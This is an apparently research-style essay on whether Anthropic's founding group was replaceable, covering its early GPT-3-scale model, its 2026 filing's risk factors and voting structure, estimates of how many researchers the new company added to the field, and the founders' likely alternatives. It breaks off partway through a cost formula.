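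Anthropic may have matched GPT-3 well before the paper appeared. A commenter in an online discussion of GPT-3's imitators guessed that the company had done so internally by mid-2021, about six months after it began. The commenter reasoned that Anthropic had the people who made GPT-3, so its model should not count as a case of outsiders catching up. No published measurement confirms the guess.

Either date is early for a company that started with no computers and no code. This is the best evidence that the founders carried the know-how in their heads. But others helped, since nearly half of the paper's authors came from outside the founding group. Training had also become cheaper since GPT-3. Nvidia's newer A100 chip was up to six times as efficient as the V100.

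Anthropic's speed also doesn't show how rare the founders' skill was, because others might have succeeded as quickly. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up founded in 2017 with none of GPT-3's authors, released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in August 2021. It had more time to prepare than Anthropic, but its release shows that a small company could build a model of that size without the founders' particular experience.

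### What Anthropic told investors

In its registration statement of October 2026, Anthropic listed the risk that it might fail to keep key staff. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted this among the "mundane" risks in a list that fills 93 of the document's 335 pages. Anthropic also listed Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk factor, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

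Such warnings are standard. American companies must disclose their risks when they sell shares to the public, and a company that omits one may be sued if it comes true. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that worries about developing talent are a typical entry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing in detail, found that filings of this type are mostly repetitive boilerplate. A company whose founders were easy to replace would probably have included much the same warning.

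The filing also describes Anthropic in 2026. Nolan reported that the company told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. In 2021 the founders and their colleagues had to do that work themselves.

The voting rules are less routine. Anthropic issued a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, to a company that the seven co-founders organised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. This control makes them hard to remove, but it doesn't show that they are hard to replace, since founders can arrange it even if other people could do their jobs. The rules also allow for the founders' departure, and Mowshowitz expects control to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust once enough of them have gone. The Trust is a body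 of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board.

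## The view that a new company added researchers to the field

People who hold the third view think the main effect of Anthropic's founding was to increase the total amount of frontier research. If OpenAI filled every post the founders left, Anthropic's posts would add to OpenAI's, and the total would go up even if all thirteen were perfectly replaceable.

### Moving researchers and adding them

A new company adds researchers if the number of people in the field goes up. It merely moves them if other employers shrink by as many people as it hires. Anthropic's staff list doesn't show which has happened, because that depends on whether the chain of vacancies its hiring creates ends with someone new to the field. If Anthropic hires an engineer from DeepMind and DeepMind replaces her with a physicist from outside the field, the field grows. If Anthropic hires a physicist who was about to join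 DeepMind, and DeepMind can't find anyone else, the field is no bigger than it would have been.

The formula s/(s + d) gives the average number of people the field gains per new post. Anthropic had roughly 25 researchers and engineers at the end of 2021. If all 25 posts were new, and s = 3 and d = 1, the field gained about 19 people. With s = 0.5 and the same d, it gained about eight. If supply was fixed (s = 0), it gained nobody, because each person Anthropic hired was one fewer for other employers. The 25 include the founders' posts, even though the founders were already in the field, because someone else could fill their old posts at OpenAI.

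The supply of researchers is closest to fixed over a short period. No employer in 2021 could produce another person who had trained GPT-3, whatever it paid, so a new company could only move the people who already had that experience. It could more easily add people to the field who needed less preparation. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, guessed in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a good programmer who already knew the mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study.

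Tom Brown had changed fields in this way himself, and it took him longer. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he said that he planned six months of study before looking for a job in AI. He then spent his first nine months at OpenAI on engineering other than machine learning. Someone who started down the same path when Anthropic opened would have started research there in spring 2022.

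The gain is also smaller if some of the posts weren't new. If OpenAI didn't replace five of the thirteen, the net number of new posts falls to 20, and the gain at s = 3 falls from 19 people to 15. The gain also shrinks if Anthropic's investors would otherwise have put their money into another AI company, because much of the hiring would then have happened there. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million investment that Anthropic raised in May 2021, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. One early investor wrote, in a comment on Remmelt Ellen's article about Anthropic, that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded the company instead. If that is right, the posts didn't depend on these particular backers, but it is still unclear what the backers would have done with their money if nobody had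 founded Anthropic.

More people don't produce proportionally more research if they have to repeat work. Brown's two main projects in Anthropic's first year were building a system for training models and getting the computers to run it on, both of which OpenAI already had.

### Where the early staff came from

Anthropic published two research papers in 2021, both in December, and 25 people wrote them. The table sorts these people by what they did shortly before they joined the company.

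| Previous work | Authors | Names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | The founding group without Daniela Amodei |
| Another large AI company | 1 | Dawn Drain (Microsoft) |
| Other work on AI | 4 | Deep Ganguli, Andy Jones, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson |
| Physics | 1 | Yuntao Bai |
| Software | 2 | Nelson Elhage, Zac Hatfield-Dodds |
| Other or unclear | 5 | Anna Chen, Tom Conerly, Nova DasSarma, Jackson Kernion, Liane Lovitt |

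Ganguli had been research director of an AI institute at Stanford University. Elhage had worked at the payments company Stripe. Hatfield-Dodds, an open-source programmer, came from the 3A Institute in Australia and was still working on a doctorate in computer science. At least seven of the 13 outsiders did not come from large AI companies, and the number could be as high as 12, depending on where the five people in the last row came from.

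The sorting is rough. Kaplan counts under OpenAI although he was also a physics professor, and Olsson had worked at OpenAI and Google before she moved to a charitable funder. The authors also aren't the whole staff. Askell and colleagues thank Daniela Amodei and three others, none of whom wrote either paper, for their support.

Brown remembers far more people coming from OpenAI. He said in the interview that about 25 had joined within a few months, nearly twice the size of the founding group. He may have been thinking of the whole team, since there were also 25 authors. If he was right, a much larger share of Anthropic's first-year team came from OpenAI than its papers suggest.

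The outsiders also did different work from the founders. Anthropic credits six people with leading its training system or doing the core work on it, and all six came from OpenAI, though Elhage, Jones and other outsiders helped. In safety research, outsiders were four of the six core researchers on Askell and colleagues' study of how to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless, and three of the four on the company's first interpretability paper. Anthropic seems to have moved an experienced training team out of OpenAI and then put most of its newcomers on safety research that used the team's models.

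Anthropic still hires people from outside machine learning. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience in the field, according to *Shape how AI meets the world*, its recent page for job applicants. The company is now many times larger than it was in 2021, so this figure is weak evidence about its staff then.

### Why they came, and where else they might have gone

Brown said that the first hundred employees "all were just there for the mission", by which he meant making sure the arrival of very powerful AI goes well. They could have had more money and prestige elsewhere, and those from OpenAI could have stayed there. OpenAI had a billion dollars in pledges, while Anthropic was a handful of people in a pandemic who did not know what, if anything, they would sell. An employee who joined in 2021 gave a similar reason in the comments on Ellen's article, and before starting had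 written down some conditions for resigning.

A co-founder has an interest in telling this story, and Brown told it to explain why a company of 2,000 people had so little office politics. But Anthropic's hiring at the time fits it. Jones wrote that the company was short of "aligned" engineers, meaning good engineers who shared its concern about AI. When he met a promising engineer, he asked for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a careful answer. One reader asked why Anthropic needed engineers to share this concern, since plenty of talented people without it would want to work there. Turning such people away made Anthropic's supply of staff less elastic, but the people it hired were less likely to have joined just any AI company otherwise.

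It is harder to say whether they would have joined another frontier lab. Ganguli is probably the best example of someone who would not have. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, reports that GPT-3 alarmed Ganguli and that he wanted to help guide the technology. His friend Jack Clark then recruited him to study how AI affects society. Ganguli was at first the only person doing this at Anthropic, and Field found no direct counterpart to his team at OpenAI or Meta, so without Anthropic he might well have stayed at Stanford. Two people he recruited later, Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, were choosing between his team and graduate school at MIT.

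Most of the others had closer alternatives to Anthropic. Jones told his readers to apply to the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as well as to Anthropic. An engineer who wanted to make large language models safer could have gone to either one, although OpenAI had fewer people to learn from after Anthropic's founders left.

The usual formula leaves out anyone who would work at Anthropic but not at another lab for the same salary, because in the formula a new employer attracts newcomers only by pushing up pay. Let m be the share of Anthropic's posts that went to such people. Each of those posts adds a whole person to the field, and only the remaining posts compete for the existing supply, so

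people added per new post = m + (1 − m) × s/(s + d)

The 12 authors from OpenAI were already at a frontier lab and don't count towards m. If about half of the 13 outsiders would have stayed away from other labs, m is about a quarter. For 25 new posts and d = 1, this gives:

| Supply elasticity s | People added if m = 0 | People added if m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
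| 1 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 20.3 |

The mission matters most if researchers were scarce. With s = 0, the only researchers Anthropic added to the field were those nobody else could attract. With s = 3, other labs could easily hire newcomers too, so it makes little difference whether Anthropic attracted such people. The "half" is a guess, and Ganguli's case alone can't support it, but a new company would add nobody only if m were zero.

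### What to compare Anthropic with

Whether adding researchers to the field is good or bad depends on what they work on. Ellen thinks Anthropic's effect was bad. He argues that the founders attracted engineers and early investors by promising to put safety first, and then competed on capabilities. In his view, this brought powerful AI so much closer that none of the company's other work could make up for it. One of Anthropic's job advertisements gives him some support. It described the company's research as continuing the team's earlier work, listing GPT-3 first, but the list also included interpretability and learning from human preferences.

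The charge fits Anthropic's later years better than its first two. Brown said that the company had an early Claude running in the chat program Slack before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic held it back from the public, partly because it was unsure whether a release would be good for the world and partly, he admitted, because it lacked the computer systems to serve many users.

Some critics also blame the split for other new AI companies, such as Inflection and Elon Musk's xAI. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. Inflection started several months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have been the cause, but Inflection has no obvious connection to Anthropic either.

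Defenders of Anthropic usually accept that it sped up AI somewhat, but they object to comparing it with a world in which no other company was building advanced AI. They say OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have kept building larger models without Anthropic, and they question whether those two would have tested their models as thoroughly for dangers or brought as much money into safety research. A commenter on Ellen's article argues that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on advanced models, the main result is that people who worry less will build them, and that any delay is small by comparison.

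The defenders use the right baseline, at least for judging what founding Anthropic changed. OpenAI would not have stopped training large models because Dario Amodei had left. But the same baseline makes their own case harder, because OpenAI and DeepMind also employed safety researchers, and several members of the founding group had been among them. Safety research that these people did at Anthropic but would have done anyway is not a gain from the new company.

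It's also hard to divide the gain between safety and capabilities. Jones wrote that Anthropic had no firm boundary between engineers and researchers, and that safety experiments on large models needed at least hundreds of thousands of lines of custom software. Much of that software is equally useful for making the models more capable. Askell and colleagues' safety research needed the 52-billion-parameter model, and the people who trained it were doing capabilities research in the ordinary sense.

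Even if people agreed on how many of the added researchers worked on capabilities and how many on safety, they could still disagree about whether adding them was good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people work on capabilities and 50 on safety, and that a new company adds ten to each. Capabilities research grows by 2% and safety research by 20%, and the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 8.5. Someone who thinks safety research can keep up if enough people do it would welcome this. Ellen thinks that nobody can make AI of this kind safe enough, in time or perhaps ever, so he would see very little value in the extra safety research and a real loss in the extra capabilities research.

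## What the founders would otherwise have done

How much the founding group added to the world's research depends on what its members would have done if they hadn't founded Anthropic, and that depends on why they hadn't. If Sam Altman had given Dario Amodei what he wanted, most of the group would probably have stayed at OpenAI together. If Amodei had resigned and then failed to agree on a plan with the others, they would have scattered. The evidence about each person is thin, but it makes some options much more likely than others.

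### Staying at OpenAI

Towards the end of 2020, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a 2026 article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, after interviewing current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Altman would have found these terms hard to accept, because a head of research who answers to the board is outside the chief executive's control, and Brockman was one of OpenAI's founders.

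Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, remembers even harsher terms. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, recorded in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others, a lawyer read from a memo that Sutskever had sent to OpenAI's independent directors. According to the memo, Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman took no firm position. Sutskever testified that the terms seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted he didn't know them precisely. He gave no date for them, so they may belong to an earlier quarrel. He also had a stake, since a head of all research would have taken over much of his authority.

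Amodei had accepted compromises before. According to the Journal's article, he considered quitting after Brockman suggested in 2017 that OpenAI could sell very powerful AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. In 2018 he agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told them they could fire him if he did a bad job. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make Amodei vice-president of research.

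The earlier bargains had ended in new quarrels, which makes them weaker evidence that another bargain was possible. A few months after the promotion, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting against him. They denied it, and Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". In June 2026, Amodei still described the problem as one of trust. Business Today quotes him asking why anyone would argue when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

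The Amodeis might have worked at OpenAI under different leaders. In November 2023, just after firing Altman, OpenAI's board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, under which Anthropic would lead OpenAI. Sutskever testified that both Amodeis were on a call about the merger, and that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles that ended the talks. Nobody had made the Amodeis a similar offer in 2020.

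Daniela Amodei had her own reasons to leave OpenAI. Brockman had been her boss at the payments company Stripe and had recruited her to OpenAI. But in 2020 he wrote a long review accusing her of abusing her power, and she answered it point by point. She later led the negotiations over the group's exit. If her brother had left, she would almost certainly have left too.

Brown had less reason to leave. His friend Brockman had helped him get into OpenAI, and in a Y Combinator interview transcribed by InfoCaptor, he said it "wasn't clear at all" at the time that leaving was right for the world. With such doubts, he could easily have stayed if there had been no new company to join. Ben Mann had done similar engineering on GPT-3 and, according to his LinkedIn profile, belonged to OpenAI's working groups on security and safety. OpenAI had good reason to keep him, and he could have continued both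 kinds of work there.

Staying at OpenAI was also a natural choice for the five members of the founding group other than the co-founders and Mann. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Daniela Amodei recalled that the seven co-founders left first and others followed shortly afterwards. Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, for example, left only after OpenAI had announced Dario Amodei's departure. They may have moved mainly because they could now join the co-founders' new company.

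The Amodeis' departure would have made OpenAI less attractive to everyone who worked for them. Daniela Amodei said that every other co-founder had reported to her or her brother, and most to both. Brown remembers the pair running a safety group and a scaling group, which worked together very well. Had they stayed at OpenAI, the people in those groups would have had new managers and perhaps new priorities.

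The founders might also have decided together whether to leave OpenAI. Suppose Dario Amodei had left and each of the four others who were hardest to replace (Brown, Mann, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) had a 40% chance of staying. On average, 1.6 of the four would stay, whether or not they decided together. If they chose independently, there would be about a 3% chance that all four stayed (0.4⁴) and a 13% chance that all four left (0.6⁴). If they always chose as a group, those chances would be 40% and 60%, and OpenAI would keep either an experienced team or none of the four.

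The founders' choices would probably have been partly linked. Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together as doctoral students at Stanford. Kaplan later helped recruit McCandlish to OpenAI. People with such ties often follow one another, though Brown had already left his friends for a year.

### Google or DeepMind

Brown spent that year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, between two periods at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had worked there too. Google knew what they could do and would very likely have rehired any of them if they had applied.

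Google would have suited some of them better than others. When Brown first looked for a job in AI, he considered DeepMind, Google Brain and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. By 2020 he had concluded from the scaling laws that he should put all his work into making models larger. Few employers could offer that. Google didn't, but its sister company DeepMind had just trained a large model, Gopher.

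DeepMind was therefore the best match for the people who had trained GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving had already moved there from OpenAI. The main drawback was probably distance, since DeepMind was based in London and the founders were in San Francisco. During the pandemic, Anthropic's early staff ate lunch on the grass in a San Francisco park, according to a 2026 Bloomberg programme that Cockatoo transcribed. A lab that wanted the whole group would have had to open an office for them or wait until they could travel.

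Dario Amodei's views also made him less likely to join Google. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of very powerful AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, and he put OpenAI in the market group. Google's product business was far larger than OpenAI's, so joining it would have taken him further from his ideal. But he might have accepted a role in a Google research group with its own budget and some protection from the rest of the company.

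Olah had less need to work for a company that wanted to build the largest model. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he discussed his plans to continue his interpretability research at Anthropic. Dario Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that this work had no commercial value when Anthropic first invested in it. An employer would have had to pay for it out of scientific interest or concern about safety, as Google had when Olah worked there. He could have done some of it almost anywhere, but OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters, so anyone who wanted to study the internals of a model that size had to work for a company that owned one.

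### A university

Kaplan could have remained a physics professor, as he had been for about six years when he began working on AI. In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its seven co-founders, he joked that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. More seriously, he said he helped found the company because he was convinced that AI would have a very large impact and required capital, and he wanted to build an institution with people he trusted.

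Kaplan's case shows why counting only jobs can be misleading. He was a consultant at OpenAI, so he could have kept the same university post and produced very different amounts of AI research, depending on whose computers he could use. He could have gone on studying how large models improve if he had used OpenAI's or DeepMind's, but with only a university's he would have had to work on small models or on theory. He had known Dario Amodei since graduate school, and if Amodei had joined another lab, Kaplan would probably have advised it.

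McCandlish had also trained as a physicist, and seems to have started at OpenAI with a fellowship on the safety team. Returning to physics would have meant giving up a central position in a fast-growing field. He recalled that when he was thinking of joining OpenAI, a colleague said they had created "a good bubble" there and wanted to bring Brown back to it. These colleagues were his best reason to stay in AI, and he would most likely have gone where Kaplan and Brown went.

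None of the others had an obvious reason to choose a university. An academic job would have given them more freedom than a company but not the computers they needed, and Brown, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had built their careers outside universities.

### Another field

Of the co-founders, Daniela Amodei and Clark had done the most work outside technology. She had worked in global health, on a political campaign and on Capitol Hill before she joined Stripe. In the conversation that Anthropic published, she said she had considered going back to public health, and very briefly to politics, when she was choosing her next job after Stripe. But that was before she joined OpenAI in 2018, and she had also looked at other technology companies then.

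By 2020, Daniela Amodei had managed research teams during the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave her new options at AI companies. She could still have gone into public health, and she described herself at Stanford as a generalist who goes where she can have the most impact. But an executive post at a technology company or a nonprofit concerned with AI seems more likely. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped to create Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, so she was well placed to find or start such a nonprofit.

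Clark seems unlikely to have returned to journalism after four years at OpenAI. He had been a reporter at Bloomberg until 2016, when he asked to become a full-time AI reporter at twice the salary, knowing that Bloomberg would refuse, and resigned the next morning. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he said that revenue from colleagues' articles about Justin Bieber had paid for articles like his about databases, and that he didn't know how news would pay for itself in future.

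Clark could have done his work elsewhere more easily than Brown or McCandlish, because a policy director doesn't need thousands of chips, though it helps to know what the next model can do before the public does. He could have stayed at OpenAI, run policy for another lab, or worked on AI at a think tank or in government.

Brown had the best alternative outside AI. He had worked at four start-ups before OpenAI, including one he co-founded, and he spent about six months considering starting another company before he chose AI. But at that time he doubted that he could contribute to AI at all. Five years later, he had led the engineering of GPT-3 and thought that much more capable models were coming soon. He would have had to give up a lot to leave AI for a start-up like the dating app he had once worked on.

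### A nonprofit safety lab

"None of us wanted to found a company," one co-founder said in the recorded conversation, and others agreed. Another, not one of the Amodeis, recalled being reluctant to leave OpenAI at all, partly because it wasn't obvious that more AI labs would make the world better off. This person then argued for a long time that the group should start a nonprofit and do only safety research. There is no evidence this direct that the group considered any other alternative to Anthropic.

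The nonprofit's problem was money. Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025) reports estimates that AI safety research backed by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, received more than $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022. The annual average over the previous seven years was less than half that. The computing needed to develop one GPT-3-like model would have cost about $36 million, before salaries. That was about a third of the field's annual funding at the new level and most of it at the old one.

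A nonprofit could have avoided this cost by studying smaller models or models that other organisations had trained. It would then have needed far less money, and by 2021 enough funding was available to pay thirteen researchers well. But the founders who cared most about scaling would have had to give up the work they were best at. They also believed that safety research needed very capable models. Dario Amodei said in the conversation that OpenAI's safety researchers had wanted larger language models because the existing ones weren't good enough to learn from human feedback.

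A nonprofit could also have lost its donors. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried created the FTX Future Fund in early 2022, and it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, but his exchange collapsed in November. A nonprofit that had used the fund to pay for computers could have been in serious trouble, although Anthropic had also taken Bankman-Fried's money and survived.

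Shortly after the departures, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that Dario Amodei was working with a different nonprofit, the new Cooperative AI Foundation (the passage is preserved in Scene Wiki's *Chris Olah*). This was probably a side role, because OpenAI had already announced that he and several colleagues were planning their own project. He was plainly interested in nonprofit work, but he doesn't seem to have wanted a purely charitable lab, since he allowed in his memo for a quarter of an ideal company to be commercial.

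If the advocate of a nonprofit had won the argument, the split would have reduced capabilities research much more than safety research. Olah and Askell could have done a good part of their later work at such a lab, at least on smaller models. Brown and McCandlish would have had much less to do there, and one or both might have preferred to stay at OpenAI.

### People who left OpenAI but did not join Anthropic

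Other people at OpenAI faced a similar choice at about the same time but chose differently. Paul Christiano started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Jackson worked on a project of his own. Some others who were worried about safety went to Redwood Research, a new AI safety nonprofit.

Christiano's and Redwood's examples make the nonprofit option more credible, since people with similar concerns and experience chose it in the same months. Neither Christiano nor Jackson went to Google or DeepMind. But this comparison understates how likely the founders would have been to join a big company, because the people who most wanted to train large models could join Anthropic, so few of them went elsewhere.

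OpenAI's alignment team gives a rough idea of how many of Anthropic's founding group would have stayed at OpenAI. The team had seven members when the group split off. In 2022 four of them were still at OpenAI and none of the other three was at Anthropic, so concern about safety was clearly not enough to make someone follow Dario Amodei. If the founding group had stayed at the same rate, about seven of the thirteen (13 × 4/7 ≈ 7.4) would have been at OpenAI in 2022.

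Seven people are a very small sample. Four of them staying would not be very surprising even if each person's chance of staying were as low as 20% or as high as 90%. The two groups also differed. The members of the alignment team had presumably been less involved in the executives' quarrels, and most of the founders had worked more closely with the Amodeis. Both differences suggest that the founders would have been less likely to stay than the alignment team.

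The departures also affected the comparison group. Oliver Habryka, who knew several of the people involved, thought that some safety-concerned employees left because they had less hope of doing safety research at OpenAI once Dario Amodei was gone. They might have stayed if Amodei had accepted a deal with Altman. So the alignment team's retention rate fits a counterfactual in which Amodei left anyway, but is probably too low for one in which he stayed.

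### Accounts given after Anthropic succeeded

The founders made most of their statements about these choices after Anthropic had become a large company. By then Dario Amodei was telling what Kahn (2025) described as the story of an accidental chief executive with an accidental business. People who took a risk and succeeded tend to remember the decision as more certain than it was. In the recorded conversation, co-founders called starting the company a duty and something they had to do. Any founder who now sees it that way will probably underestimate how close they came to doing something else.

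Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise safety. According to the Journal's article, it presents itself as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, and a departure over principle suits that image better than one over jobs and recognition. The reporters found both motives. Amodei felt that Altman played down his part in OpenAI's success, and he was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. The balance between these motives affects what the founders would otherwise have done, because Altman could have dealt with a complaint about recognition by giving Amodei more of it, but a disagreement about OpenAI's whole direction would have been harder to settle.

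Even Daniela and Dario Amodei describe the decision to leave OpenAI differently. Daniela said at Stanford that the group was "running towards something" rather than away from something. Dario told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because OpenAI's leaders didn't seem to take the issues seriously. If his account is the better one, a change of leadership might have been enough to keep them, whereas if hers is, Altman could have offered very little. The merger talks of 2023 fit his account better.

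Some of the evidence predates Anthropic's success. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times article from May 2021, in which two people familiar with the split traced it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei also took more than 200 pages of notes while he was at OpenAI, and The New Yorker used them for an investigation in 2026. He couldn't have known then how Anthropic would turn out, though he was writing during the dispute. Both sources are better evidence of the conflict than of where he would have gone next.

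Later statements are most useful when they fit the company's story badly. Brown didn't need to admit that he was unsure about leaving, and the advocate of a nonprofit didn't need to say that another AI lab might have been bad for the world. Reluctant founders can also be appealing, so these remarks may be embellished too. But they include specific doubts and a specific alternative, which a general statement about duty does not.

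### Rough estimates

The ranges in this table are judgements, and others could reasonably differ. They estimate where the thirteen would mainly have worked in 2021 and 2022 if neither Anthropic nor a close copy of it had existed. They exclude the possibility that the group might have founded much the same company a year later, since that would only have been a delay.

| Option | Members of the founding group, out of 13 | Chance for Dario Amodei |
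|---|---|---|
| Staying at OpenAI | 4–7 | 10–25% |
| Google, DeepMind or another AI company | 2–4 | 25–45% |
| A nonprofit safety lab | 1–4 | 25–45% |
| A university | 0–1 | 0–10% |
| Another field or an unrelated start-up | 0–2 | 0–10% |

The upper figure for OpenAI comes from the alignment team. The lower one assumes that both Amodeis left and that most of the people who had worked for them followed within two years. The university row is so low because it counts Kaplan only if he had stopped consulting for AI companies. The range for nonprofits is wide because the outcome depended on an argument within the group. If the advocate for a nonprofit had persuaded Dario Amodei, several others would probably have gone along.

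By these estimates, between six and eleven of the thirteen would have kept working for companies that built AI. Most of the capabilities research they did in Anthropic's first two years therefore replaced similar work they would have done elsewhere. It is harder to estimate how much safety research they would have done, because a nonprofit might have given some of them more time for it than Anthropic did, while OpenAI or Google might have given them less.

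## How many people could train a large model in 2021

How well OpenAI could replace the founders depended partly on how many other people could train a large language model. When the founders left, in early 2021, probably about 100 others could, and only about half of them had built a model as large as GPT-3. Many more people could have learned, but the jobs with more responsibility took years to learn, and nobody could practise without an employer who had enough computers.

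### Who had built a GPT-3-like model

The best list of such models is in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for the think tank Rethink Priorities. It examines how other groups caught up with GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it in 2022, mostly on case studies of nine models, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He warns that he often generalises from a few cases and that many of his estimated ranges span a factor of ten.

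Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every word, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He searched up to September 2022 and found 13 such models, including GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 |
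| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | September 2021 | 137 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Late 2021 | 530 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 (trained by December 2020) | 280 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | 260 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 |
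| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration started by the company Hugging Face | July 2022 | 176 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI (China) | August 2022 | 130 |

Eleven companies or partnerships built these models, and eight of them had one by the end of 2021. The list is a minimum because it leaves out Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which passed the same threshold, and any model that a company or government kept secret. But Cottier was only 50% confident that HyperClova was as powerful as GPT-3.

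GPT-3's core team had about 25 people and OPT-175B's had 11. Only OpenAI and DeepMind are known to have finished a GPT-3-like model by the time the founders left. If DeepMind's core team for Gopher was about as large as GPT-3's, roughly 50 people had helped to build one by then. Eight teams had done so by the end of 2021, and at 11 to 25 people each, they would total between 90 and 200. About 40% of a typical team worked on infrastructure, such as splitting the model across chips and keeping the chips busy, so perhaps 35 to 80 people had done that work.

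More people could have done the work than had done it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had each trained a model with at least eight billion parameters before GPT-3 came out. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" to match GPT-3 even before OpenAI built it, but that it might not have been a priority. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful. Three more teams of 11 to 25 people bring the total for early 2021 to about 100. The total is rough because nobody knows how many of these people could have led such a project rather than helped with it.

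### Seven months or 23

DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3 came out. People who think the founders were easy to replace can cite Gopher, and people who disagree can cite OPT, but neither delay measures how long it takes to build such a model.

Meta's team had a trained model about 78 days after starting the project, and the company published its paper about four months later. So Meta started roughly 16 months into the 23-month period. DeepMind had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so Gopher took longer than seven months. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 added "an organizational push" to work already under way.

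If everyone worked full-time, GPT-3 took 25 people about 92 days, or roughly 6.3 person-years, and OPT took 11 people 78 days, or 2.4 person-years. The labour needed fell by more than 60% in two years, as chips improved and researchers published more of what they knew. A successor at OpenAI in 2021 would have had only some of these advantages.

Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, another group would have made one of those discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. That is a guess, but it fits the fact that several companies had the means and had not yet decided to try.

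### Computing power first, expertise second

Rethink Priorities ranks computing power as the main obstacle for groups that wanted a GPT-3-like model, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Every successful group could spend between $1 million and $10 million on computing. Cottier estimates that an average project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81.

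Skilled people may be scarce even if the salary bill is low. Cottier notes that his estimate leaves out the cost of finding people who are good enough. The estimate also depends heavily on pay. Ten engineers who each earn $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. At $1 million a year each, they would cost $5 million, nearly as much as the roughly $6 million Meta spent on computing for OPT, including trial runs.

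The ranking also describes outsiders, and OpenAI was not one. Microsoft had already built it a supercomputer, so a lack of skill was more likely to hold it back than the lack of computers that stopped most other groups. That shortage elsewhere also helped OpenAI recruit, because a capable engineer who could not train a large model at a university could have done so at OpenAI.

Money can make up for some lack of skill. Cottier built a simple model of this, which one can write as

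computing bill = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

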